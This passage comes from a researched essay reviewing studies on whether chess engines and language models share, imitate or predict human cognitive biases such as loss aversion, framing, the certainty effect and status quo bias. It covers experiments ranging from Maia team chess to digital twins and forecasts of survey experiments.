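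This kind of vote preserves a bias only if the bias affects the most common answer. Around half the people in Chapman and Snowberg's surveys were loss tolerant, so a program that always gave the most common answer might accept the $6 and $5 coin bet, even though many of the people it learned from would refuse.

### The skill setting inside a chess model

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models to predict moves in written records of 16 million Lichess games, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. From the larger model's internal activity, a simple classifier could tell with 90.5% accuracy whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The same method reached 69.3% on an untrained network. Estimating the players' skill evidently helped the model predict their next moves.

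To test whether the model used this information, Karvonen averaged its internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding the difference to the model's activity during play raised its win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting it lowered the win rate to 11.9%. Almost any interference could make a model play worse, so the drop alone would be weak evidence, although more than 98% of the model's moves were still legal.

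Games that began with 20 random moves gave better evidence. The model won only 16.7% of them, but adding the skill difference raised this to 43.2%. Karvonen's explanation is that the random moves looked like weak play, so the model predicted more weak moves. Consistent with this, the classifier labelled 99.4% of such games as low-skill. If this is right, the model made mistakes it could have avoided, because its task was to continue the game as weak players would. Its bad moves would therefore be a poor guide to how well it could play. Tests of general language models face the same problem, because a biased answer may be a prediction of what a person would write.

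### Strong engines with weak partners

An assistant has to predict the mistakes of the person it is helping and also make good decisions while that person makes some of them. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* using a form of team chess. Each team had a strong program and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decided which of them played it. The two could not consult each other. Both teams' weak program was the Maia network trained on players rated around 1100. One team's strong program was Leela, and the other's was one of the programs in this table.

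| Strong program | How it works | Score against Leela's team | Score against Leela in ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead program | Uses Maia to predict the weak partners, and Leela to judge positions | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Maia with search | Looks ahead using only Maia's predictions and judgments | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Retrained Leela | Learns from team games between Leela and Maia | 55.0% | 12.5% |
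| Maia | Plays like the weak partner | 7.5% | 0.0% |

Scores count a draw as half a win. The first three programs lost most of their ordinary games against Leela but beat Leela's team. The look-ahead program avoided positions that its partner would mishandle and set traps for the opposing team's weak player. By the usual standard, its own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing 1.37 percentage points of its chance of winning per move, compared with 1.16. But they were better choices with a weak partner, because its partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

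The last row most directly tests whether sharing someone's errors is enough to help them. A second copy of Maia, with exactly the same weaknesses as its teammate, replaced the strong partner, and the team scored only 7.5%. The best program kept its prediction of its partner separate from its judgment of the position, much as Yudkowsky imagined, but it relied on Maia, an imitator, for those predictions. This is evidence against the claim that a system must share people's errors to make use of them, but it doesn't show that the system could have learned about those errors without any imitation.

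The retrained Leela was a single network trained on both Maia's moves and Leela's. Another version, trained only on Leela's moves from such games, did better in ordinary chess, scoring 36.5% against Leela, though it also had more games to learn from. In team chess it did slightly worse than the retrained Leela, scoring 52%. Learning the weak partner's moves seems to have helped with teamwork but made the network's own play worse.

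All these programs depended on a suitable model of the partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the weak players with a version of Stockfish that was about as strong as Maia but made different mistakes, the look-ahead program's score fell from 66.5% to 44.0%. But a rough model was often good enough. With partners trained to imitate 23 particular Lichess players, the program modeled each one with the standard Maia network nearest to that player's rating, and its median score was 53.3%. None of the experiments used human partners, who might also have learned to anticipate the stronger program.

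### How far chess resembles everyday judgment

Knowing that a chess player wants to win removes the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. But if a father deliberately lets his daughter take his queen, an engine and any program that relies on it will count the move as a blunder. Such games are rare on Lichess, but people often have mixed or hidden goals when they spend money or make promises. There is also no engine that can calculate whether someone should clean the house or go to the party.

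Chess blunders also differ from biases such as anchoring and framing, which are responses to an irrelevant number or a choice of words. A player usually blunders by overlooking a reply. Players may well have everyday biases too. For example, they might continue a failing attack because they have already sacrificed a piece for it. But a match rate doesn't distinguish such a decision from an oversight, and none of these studies tested for sunk-cost effects or loss aversion.

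Lichess has recorded more than a billion games, including the exact position before every move. A program that helps someone manage their money would have far fewer decisions to learn from, and its data would often leave out what the person had seen or been told before each one.

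## Tests of language models' own choices for human biases

Ordinary text is the largest record of people's everyday decisions. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of this text, a stage called pretraining. If people who write about coin bets usually turn them down, a model will predict their words better if it expects a refusal, so training reinforces the human pattern whether or not the refusal is reasonable.

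Developers then train the model to answer requests. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good answers, many of them written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer. Someone who hates losing money might write or prefer a cautious answer, so either step could add a bias. But the text the model learned from earlier also includes statistics textbooks and articles about common errors. A model can learn to predict a refusal from a nervous investor and a calculation from a statistician, and it isn't obvious which of them its own choices will resemble.

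### Putting psychology questions to a model

Researchers usually test a model for a bias by giving it a classic psychology question as a decision of its own. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tests this way for the certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to a guaranteed outcome. In one question, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In another, it chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. Both probabilities are four times as high in the second question, so anyone who weights the value of each outcome by its probability should choose the same amount both times. People tend to take the $4,000 gamble in the first question and the certain $3,000 in the second.

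The bias score is the difference in how often a model picks the $3,000 option in the two versions. If it picks that option 90% of the time when the payout is certain and 70% when it isn't, the score is 0.20. A score of 1 is the largest possible bias in the human direction, and −1 is the largest in the opposite direction. A model that always takes the $3,000 is cautious, but it scores zero because its choice doesn't change. Scores can also reflect habits unrelated to the bias. In another of these tests, the original GPT-3 almost always picked whichever option came last.

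A harder problem is that "you" is ambiguous. When a question ends with "What is your choice?", a model may work out the best option, or it may give the answer that a person would probably write underneath such a question. In the second case, the model would reproduce a human bias without sharing it. Karvonen's chess model may have done something similar when it played badly after random openings. Models do not win or lose money in these tests, so there is no penalty for a role-played answer.

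Some tests make it harder to tell a model's own choices from its imitation of people. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted models to respond as participants and scored how rational their answers were. Larger models generally scored higher. However, the tests included a questionnaire about controlling one's emotions, which a model has little basis for answering except how people fill in such forms.

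Early models often failed these tests in ways that people don't. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve reasoning tasks, ten times each. GPT-4 reached the right answer by sound reasoning 69.2% of the time. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error most often, in 21.7% of its answers. Most wrong answers were illogical rather than typically human, and the same model often gave different answers to the same question. These models are several generations old, and their errors may show mainly that they were bad at reasoning.

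### Human preferences and rational beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) separated questions about preferences from questions about beliefs. One preference question gives the model $1,000 and offers it either another $500 for certain or a 50% chance of another $1,000. A second version gives it $2,000 and makes it choose between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and having an equal chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first version and gamble in the second. Belief questions have a correct answer, such as whether a coin is due for tails after a run of heads.

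Twelve models each answered six preference questions and ten belief questions 100 times. An answer counted as rational if it fitted expected utility theory or the rules of probability, and as human-like if it was irrational in the way most people's answers are. The largest and newest model from each company gave these results.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (out of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (out of 10) |
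|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Smaller and older models gave human-like answers to fewer preference questions and correct answers to fewer belief questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. On belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on all ten. The increase in human-like preferences was statistically significant between generations of models, but not between small and large models of the same generation.

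The other models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B. All twelve came out in 2023 or 2024, so the results are for an earlier generation of models, even though the paper is recent. Bini and colleagues published it as a working paper, without peer review.

They suggest that human feedback pushes models towards human preferences, while more data and computing power help models answer probability questions correctly. They did not test either explanation experimentally, but both are plausible because the two kinds of question differ. A rater can check a probability by calculating it, but a preference has no correct answer in the same sense, so the rater may favour the choice that feels natural.

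The division between preferences and beliefs was imperfect. In one task, models saw a graph of a fluctuating quantity and forecast its next values. People doing this task expect high or low values to persist longer than they do. The small models made the same error. The large ones forecast the next value nearly correctly but made the human error when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling the large models more about how the numbers were generated made their short-term forecasts worse, although it makes no difference to people's forecasts.

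Bini and colleagues also tested whether the answers depend on who the model takes "you" to be. They added a sentence asking the model to think of itself as either a rational investor or a real-world retail investor. The first increased rational answers to preference questions by 4.3% on average, and the second reduced them by 3.9%. The second instruction should have made little difference if the models were already playing an ordinary person, as should the first if they were already trying to follow the theory. The results fit neither account neatly, and both effects were small, so a single sentence about the model's role doesn't explain most of the human-like answers.

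### Games with a score

Models look less human when their choices earn points. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three standard tasks, 120 per task. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs to reduce the chance of a model recognising a task from its training text.

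In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly draws cards from four decks without knowing what they contain. Two decks pay well at first but lose money over time, while the other two pay less but make money overall. All five models chose the good decks more often than people did. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from the two good decks, which had the same long-term value. Each model favoured one of them, but the models differed in which one.

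Four of the five models nevertheless appeared more loss averse than people in this task. Here "loss aversion" is a number in a statistical model of how players learn, for how strongly a penalty affects their later choices. Reacting strongly to penalties may help a player avoid the bad decks, so it isn't clearly a mistake. Refusing the $6 and $5 coin bet is different, because the odds are known and there is nothing to learn.

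In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players know the odds. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets some of their points on the colour of that box. The models almost always chose the more common colour, while people sometimes didn't, especially when the split was close to even. People bet cautiously when the split was six to four and bet more as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds, and earned the highest scores.

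The models' betting, which Li and colleagues describe as rigid, is close to what would maximize expected value. If a correct guess wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, even a bet at six to four gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the stake, so betting as much as possible gives the highest expected return. People bet more cautiously than this, although someone with a 40% chance of being left with almost nothing has a reason to hold back.

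Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30% and scored worse than people. It also gave the most human-like answers to the preference questions of Bini and colleagues. "Near-optimal" therefore describes most of the models on most of the tasks, but not all. Even so, several models outperformed people, and where the models departed from the best strategy, they often did so differently from people. Both findings count against the view that training on human text reliably passes on human biases.

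### Copying the people in the prompt

In *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026), Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether models adopt human preferences they have just read about. They ran each version of a prompt in 100 separate sessions on each of two models released in 2024, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5.

The first study used two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt gave examples of people favoring one currency, such as preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a certain payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of either currency with equal probability. When the certain payment was also 10 units, and so worth as much as the lottery, the model copied the human preference in 37.5% of sessions, accepting the payment in the currency people preferred but not in the other. When the payment was 5 units, half the lottery's value, it still did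 so in 17% of sessions.

Following other people's preferences can be sensible, since they may know something about a currency that you don't. The second study was designed to rule out this reason by telling the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People would choose the 12 Tenits even if they thought the two currencies were equally valuable, so their choice isn't evidence that they favour Tenits. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o cited people's preference for Tenits in every explanation it gave.

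The prompt's wording encouraged this apparent error of reasoning. Before the examples, it contained the statement that the currencies were equal "but people tend to treat them differently". A reader who assumes that the examples illustrate this statement will conclude that people like Tenits more. Gigerenzer makes a similar point about framing.

In the third study, the models read about a fictitious experiment in which people could accept or reject six coin bets, each offering a win of $6 against a loss of between $2 and $7. One version of the prompt described loss-averse people, 60% of whom rejected the bet with a $5 loss, and the other described gain-seeking people, 80% of whom accepted it. The models then decided whether to accept each bet themselves. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, from the loss at which the model began to refuse in each session.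 If a model accepted a possible loss of $4 but refused $5, its λ was between 6/5 and 6/4, which they recorded as 1.35.

After reading about loss-averse people, GPT-4o had an average λ of about 1.24 and Qwen had an average of 1.74. After reading about gain-seeking people, the averages were 1.07 for GPT-4o and about 0.93 for Qwen. The size of the experiment, 10,583 participants or 43, made almost no difference, and Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copied what they read regardless of how reliable the sample was.

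That conclusion is only partly fair, because 43 people are enough to settle some of these questions. If 60% of them reject a bet, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the wider population could be evenly split. If 80% accept it, the margin is about 12 points, so a majority of the population clearly favors the bet. A statistician would trust the small study less, but would still expect the two groups of people to differ.

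The fourth study used real research that described loss aversion as a bias. Each model read the summary of one of three meta-analyses, or no text, and then considered a longer list of coin bets. The meta-analyses were the one by Brown and colleagues, the analysis of financial lotteries that found a λ of 1.31, and a sceptical reanalysis that Yechiam co-wrote.

| What the model read | λ reported for people | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen's λ |
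|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' summary | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| The sceptical reanalysis | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Without any text to read, GPT-4o had a λ of only 1.09. When it read Brown and colleagues' full paper instead of the summary, its λ was 1.52. Yechiam and Tarabeih describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which research on a bias produces the bias in models that read it.

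The wording of the prompt may explain GPT-4o's answers. It began: "Answer the following questions using *only* the information provided below." The summary covered how people respond to losses and nothing about how an AI should respond, so a model that followed the instruction had to base its answers on human behaviour. In the last two studies, the descriptions of the bets also gave what "they", the people in the experiment, would win or lose before asking whether "you" would accept. GPT-4o's answers after reading the summary therefore look more like loss aversion reproduced on request than a bias it shares, and its λ of 1.09 without any text is a better guide to its own choices.

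The invitation can't explain everything, because the first three studies had no such instruction and the first asked for the model's "own preferences". But the copying also depended on how the researchers collected the answers. When GPT-4o considered all the coin bets together, what it had read about people affected its choices only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so copying cost nothing. A stable aversion to losses should not disappear when the bets are presented together.

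An experiment by Bini and colleagues provides better evidence of unwanted copying. They told models to be rational investors, gave them a summary of prospect theory and warned them to avoid the mistakes it described. On three questions about risk, this reduced rational answers by about 29% and increased human-like ones by about 20%, compared with models given neither the instructions nor the summary. Bini and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded the models. Whatever the cause, the models were not simply following instructions to imitate people, because they had been told to do the opposite.

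A machine doesn't necessarily keep an accurate description of a bias separate from its own decisions. The system in the coin-bet example did so by design, but a language model uses the same network to read the description and make the decision, and in these older models the description affected the decision. This doesn't prove that separation is impossible in a language model, but developers would have to test for it.

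### Human choices by a different route

A model can also make the same choices as people for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this with a theory of how context affects shopping. According to the theory, people first decide what kind of purchase they are making, by comparing it with past ones. If they see a jar of jam as a treat, they pay more attention to quality, and if they see it as a routine purchase, they pay more attention to price. The value of a jar with quality q and price p is

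u = α_Q·q − α_P·p

where α_Q and α_P are the weights on quality and price. Suppose that a fancy jar scores 80 for quality and costs $8, while a standard one scores 60 and costs $5. With α_Q at 0.1 and α_P at 1, the extra quality is worth 2 and the extra cost is 3, so the shopper buys the standard jar. If seeing the jam as a treat doubles α_Q, the extra quality is worth 4 and the shopper buys the fancy one.

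Sun and colleagues gave 12 models about 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium version of a product. The models included several from 2026, such as GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, and smaller open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Some prompts first said that the buyer had just earned a small reward and deserved a treat, while others said that this was an ordinary purchase. Other pairs of cues contrasted a gift card with a bank account, or a specialist shop's page with a list sorted by price.

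Every model chose the premium product more often after cues suggesting pleasure than after cues suggesting practicality, on average more than twice as often. Other results also fitted the theory. The cues mattered most when the model was undecided without them. On a neutral question, models chose the premium product 74% of the time when eight earlier examples in the prompt all suggested pleasure, and 49% of the time when all eight suggested practicality.

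Sun and colleagues found the difference by varying the prices and quality slightly to estimate how much weight the models gave to each. They could do this for only ten of the models because the necessary probabilities were unavailable for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. If a model decided as the theory says people do, a cue about treats would make it less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. Another 12% showed the opposite of both, and the remaining 62% showed one change in the predicted direction and one in the opposite direction.

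If the direction of each change were random, about 25% of combinations would show the human pattern, so 26% is weak support for a shared mechanism. The models were not choosing carelessly, however. Doubling the premium product's relative price reduced how often they chose it by 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality increased how often they chose it by 44 points.

More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to context. The largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, although the two larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen 3 model. Sun and colleagues also had the four Qwen 3 models write out their reasoning before answering, a method called chain of thought. This increased the effect in two of the models and reduced it in none.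 Researchers often attribute such effects in people to limited attention. If that explanation applied here, larger models and longer reasoning should have reduced the effect.

The effect may not be a bias. If someone tells an assistant that they have earned a treat, recommending the better jam is a sensible response to what they want. Sun and colleagues themselves suggest that the models may infer the user's preferences from the context. The cue about how the buyer is paying is a better test, because a gift card doesn't make the jam taste better. It had the smallest effect, increasing premium choices by 36%, compared with 248% for the cue about deserving a treat. You would expect this if much of the overall effect came from understanding what the buyer wants.

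The comparison with people is limited because no human participants answered the same questions, and the predictions came from a theory and earlier experiments. If the theory is right about people, though, the results weaken the argument that a system with human biases could understand people by simulating them. A model that buys the fancy jam as often as people do, but for other reasons, could still be wrong about how people would react to a higher price. The results do not show whether models can forecast human choices by some other means.

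### Where in training the biases arise

Itzhak and colleagues found in 2023 that models became more biased after developers tuned them to follow instructions. On the certainty effect, the original GPT-3 scored 0.00, a version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and a later version also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. The score of Mistral, a small open model, rose from 0.03 to 0.29. GPT-4 still showed the effect, but less strongly than its predecessor.

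They found a similar increase in belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. For example, "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" sounds right, but the conclusion does not follow, because the transparent gems might all be other kinds of gem. On one measure of this bias, the three versions of GPT-3 scored 0.04, 0.55 and 0.65.

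Those scores could mean that tuning created the bias or revealed one that was already there. The versions of GPT-3 with higher belief bias were also more accurate at judging arguments. A model that can barely follow the question doesn't answer consistently enough for a conclusion's believability to skew its answers, so it may need some competence before it can show the bias. OpenAI had not published exactly how the versions differed, which makes it hard to attribute the change to tuning alone.

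Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping instruction data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeating each combination three times to measure the effect of chance, and tested the resulting models for 32 biases. If the instruction data caused the biases, models tuned on the same data should have had similar scores, whereas if pretraining caused them, the similar scores should have been among models that shared a pretrained model.

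The models' biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. On a measure of how well the models fell into groups, where 1 is perfect, grouping them by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups were far from distinct, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. Chance also affected the biases, since some nearly vanished in one training run and were strong in another.

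The experiment used small, older models. It shows that biases depend on the pretrained model, but not which part of pretraining produces them, because OLMo and T5 differ in both design and pretraining text. The researchers swapped only instruction data, so they did not test whether human feedback makes preferences more human, as Bini and colleagues suspect.

Training might even make a bias stronger than it is in people. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder state this finding in the title of their 2025 paper, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. One well-known moral bias is omission bias, which *CogBias* (2026) defines as judging harmful inaction less harshly than an equally harmful action. For example, a parent might refuse a vaccine that is safer than the disease because harm from the vaccine would feel like the parent's own doing.

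A language model could show a human bias more often than people do if it nearly always gave the most common human answer. If 60% of people facing a moral dilemma would rather do nothing, such a model would choose to do nothing almost every time. Common chess errors become more frequent in the same way when a program always plays the move a human would most likely make. Human feedback could also push the model toward doing nothing if most raters preferred that answer.

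## Tests of how well language models predict human choices

A model's own choices, whether human-like or rational, may not show how well it predicts people's choices. To test its predictions, researchers need records of what people actually chose. In a large test of models from 2024, the models neither chose between gambles as people do nor predicted people's choices very well.

### Predicting choices between gambles

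*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. A problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The researchers kept the 9,831 problems that showed people the probabilities and gave them feedback.

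They asked the models to predict which gamble a participant would choose, estimate what share of participants would choose each gamble, or answer which one "you" would choose. When the models predicted a participant's choice without reasoning first, their answers were erratic. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with a correlation of 0.60 with people's choices, but it seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems. With chain of thought, the models' predictions became more consistent and much closer to the choices that maximize expected value.

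| Model, with chain of thought | Correlation of its predictions with expected value | Correlation of its predictions with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. The error figures that Liu and colleagues report imply that GPT-4o predicted the option with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems, while most people chose that option in about 74%.

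When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done. Telling the models about the participants' backgrounds made little difference. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the training text may explain why the models' predictions were too rational, because writers and editors remove many mistakes from articles and books before publication.

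In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini simulated people's choices in several series of lotteries. Both chose more cautiously than the real participants, although o1-mini came closer. A model that always expected people to maximize expected value would not overestimate their caution, so the assumption of rationality can't explain every error.

### Inferring preferences from choices

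Liu and colleagues also gave the models the 47 choices that Jern and colleagues had used to study how people infer preferences. The models compared all 1,081 pairs of choices and picked the one in each pair that more strongly suggested that the person liked a certain candy or could tolerate a certain electric shock. The researchers turned these comparisons into a ranking. They also shuffled the items and changed the task's format so that a model could not simply repeat the published results.

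With chain of thought, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking for candies and 0.87 for shocks. People depart further from the rational models for shocks, and there GPT-4o's ranking correlated more strongly with the human ranking than with the best rational model's (0.74). So although GPT-4o had misjudged what people would choose, it was very good at matching what people conclude from someone else's choice.

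Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned how people expect others to act, and people expect others to act more rationally than they really do. This could also explain why a model's simulated choices seem human to readers, who judge them by the same expectations. An assistant with these expectations would probably mistake its user's biases for preferences, as human observers do.

The evidence for this conclusion comes from two different tasks, because nobody asked people to predict the choices in the gamble dataset. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite Faro and Rottenstreich's finding that people expect others to be closer to risk neutral than they are, but still correctly predict whether others will avoid or seek risk. GPT-4o may have expected more rationality than people do. The models clearly overestimated how often people maximize expected value, but the experiment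 can't show whether human forecasters would have overestimated it as much.

### Asking one model for a choice and a prediction

Few studies ask the same model both what it would choose and what people would choose. This is the most direct way to tell whether a model shares a human bias or only represents it. If its own choices followed expected value but its predictions matched people's biased choices, it would represent the bias without sharing it.

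In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o used chain of thought either to predict a participant's choice or to choose for "you". Its answers had a correlation with expected value of 0.94 when it predicted and 0.90 when it chose, and it did not show human attitudes to risk in either role. This is further evidence that training on human text doesn't reliably give a model human biases. But the experiment doesn't show an unbiased system understanding biased people, because GPT-4o's predictions for others were almost the same as its own choices.

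A simulation theorist would expect this result if the model used one decision process for both tasks. The result would also occur if the model had a general belief that people are rational and applied it to itself. The researchers meant the "you" version to simulate a participant, so even those answers may not reflect GPT-4o's own preferences.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how players answer when they simply pick an option, guess what someone else would pick, or try to choose the same option as another player. One question offers a win of champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. When people had to guess or coordinate, they overwhelmingly chose money. Models trying to coordinate most often chose chocolate, and their guesses were spread more evenly over the options. On this question, the models matched people less well when they tried to anticipate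 another player than when they simply picked. One question about prizes is a small basis for a general conclusion, but a good separate model of people would produce the opposite result.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models judged whether a reply would change the mind of someone who had posted an opinion. In one version, the model played the poster, and in the other it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. The researchers estimated how much features of the post and reply, such as their length, affected the judgments. Most features had effects closer to the human pattern when the model was an observer, but the effect of the reply's length was further from it.

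The researchers suggest that a model playing the poster has to adopt the poster's opinion while also judging the reply on its merits, and that the two tasks interfere with each other. If so, a model may predict people better by describing them from the outside than by imagining being them. That would favour a theory over simulation, but both versions asked about someone else, and neither tested the model's own beliefs.

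A better test would reward the model separately for the money it wins on its own bets and for the accuracy of its predictions about people with different attitudes to losses.

### Telling a model to be biased

If a model predicts that people will be more rational than they are, an obvious remedy is to tell it that they are biased. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested this with newer models. First, a chatbot gave each of 1,648 people one of six decisions to make. Three tested for framing and three for status quo bias, which is favouring an option because it is the current arrangement. In one of the status quo decisions, people imagined choosing between jobs at two colleges, and some read that they already worked at one of them.

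Before each decision, some people had an easy conversation about topics such as their taste in music. Others had to compare artists' fees and ratings and remember the details. Six decisions and two kinds of conversation made 12 cases, and people showed a statistically reliable bias in six of them. They showed status quo bias in the college decision and a budget decision after either conversation. In two of the three framing problems, they showed a bias only after the harder conversation. The third framing problem and an investment decision produced no reliable bias, although a small effect could have gone unnoticed in groups of a few dozen people.

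The researchers then gave language models each participant's background and conversation and asked them to respond as that person. In the simplest instruction, they told the model only that it was a participant in a study. In another, they told it to act as a human highly susceptible to biases such as framing, status quo bias and anchoring, and to lean towards intuitive and sometimes irrational judgments.

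The next table shows the results for GPT-4.1 after the easy conversation. The values are Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions. A rise from 50% to 72% gives about 0.46, and a rise from 1% to 99% gives about 2.74.

| Decision | People | GPT-4.1 as a participant | GPT-4.1 told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease treatment (framing) | 0.21 | 1.77 | 0.69 |
| Restaurant distance (framing) | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
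| Public transport (framing) | 0.23 | 2.22 | 0.35 |
| Budget (status quo) | 0.78 | 1.50 | 2.78 |
| Investment (status quo) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.77 |
| College job (status quo) | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

When GPT-4.1 was told only that it was a participant, its answers matched people's on whether a bias appeared in 9 of the 12 cases. When the researchers told it to be biased, this fell to 7, because it now showed biases where people had shown none. In the investment decision, people were almost unaffected by which option was the current one, but the model told to be biased nearly always kept the current option. This was consistent with the instruction, which had named status quo bias, but it no longer predicted what these participants did.

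Pilli and Nallur's score of 9 out of 12 overstates GPT-4.1's accuracy because it counts only whether a bias appeared, not how large it was. In the college decision, both people and the model favoured the current job, but the effect was far larger in the model. Telling the model to be biased also made two of the framing effects smaller and closer to the human ones, so the instruction's influence was unpredictable as well as too strong.

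Pilli and Nallur also checked how often GPT-4.1 correctly predicted an individual's choice. In the public transport problem, it was right 47% of the time when given only the person's background and 63% when also given the earlier conversation. But its accuracy barely changed when they replaced the person's replies with random text, so the model evidently relied more on the kind of conversation than on what the person said in it.

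### Digital twins

More information about a person might help a language model predict their choices. In this research, a digital twin is a language model that receives someone's earlier survey answers and other details, then answers new questions as that person. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether twins reproduced 16 biases and related effects that researchers had already found in the people the twins copied.

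DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16. Two earlier DeepSeek models reproduced 7 each, Qwen 2.5 Max and gpt-oss-120b reproduced 6, and Gemma 4 31B reproduced 5. Most of the failures were in the direction of rationality:

| Task | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Showed the usual effect | The effect ran the opposite way in every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash |
| Framing | Choices depended on the wording | None of the DeepSeek models reproduced this |
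| Guessing a series of random outcomes | 30% always guessed the likelier outcome | All the models did |
| Refusing a vaccine that is safer than the disease | About 45% typically refuse | 0.2% to 9.4% in the five models with reported figures |

The twins failed to reproduce anchoring for a different reason. The question was how many countries there are in Africa, and the models mostly gave the correct answer, 54, whatever number they were shown first. Qwen 2.5 Max did so 99.95% of the time. The twins failed to set aside their knowledge, much like people under the curse of knowledge, but here the mistake made them look less biased.

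The vaccine result contrasts with Cheung, Maier and Lieder's finding that models show a stronger omission bias than people do in moral decisions. The two studies used different models and dilemmas. Developers also train models to give sound medical advice, and a model may keep giving that advice when asked to play a patient who would refuse the vaccine.

On average, the twins' answers were 68 to 72% accurate. But the correlation between a twin's answer to a question and its human counterpart's answer was usually below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks it was no better than chance. A twin can achieve high accuracy by giving the answers most people give, even if it can't predict a particular person's mistakes, as an assistant with only one user would need to do.

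### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models do better when the task is to compare groups of people. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects, such as how much reading a message changed people's answers. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer in the role of many different Americans, with and without each message, and took the difference between the two sets of answers as its prediction.

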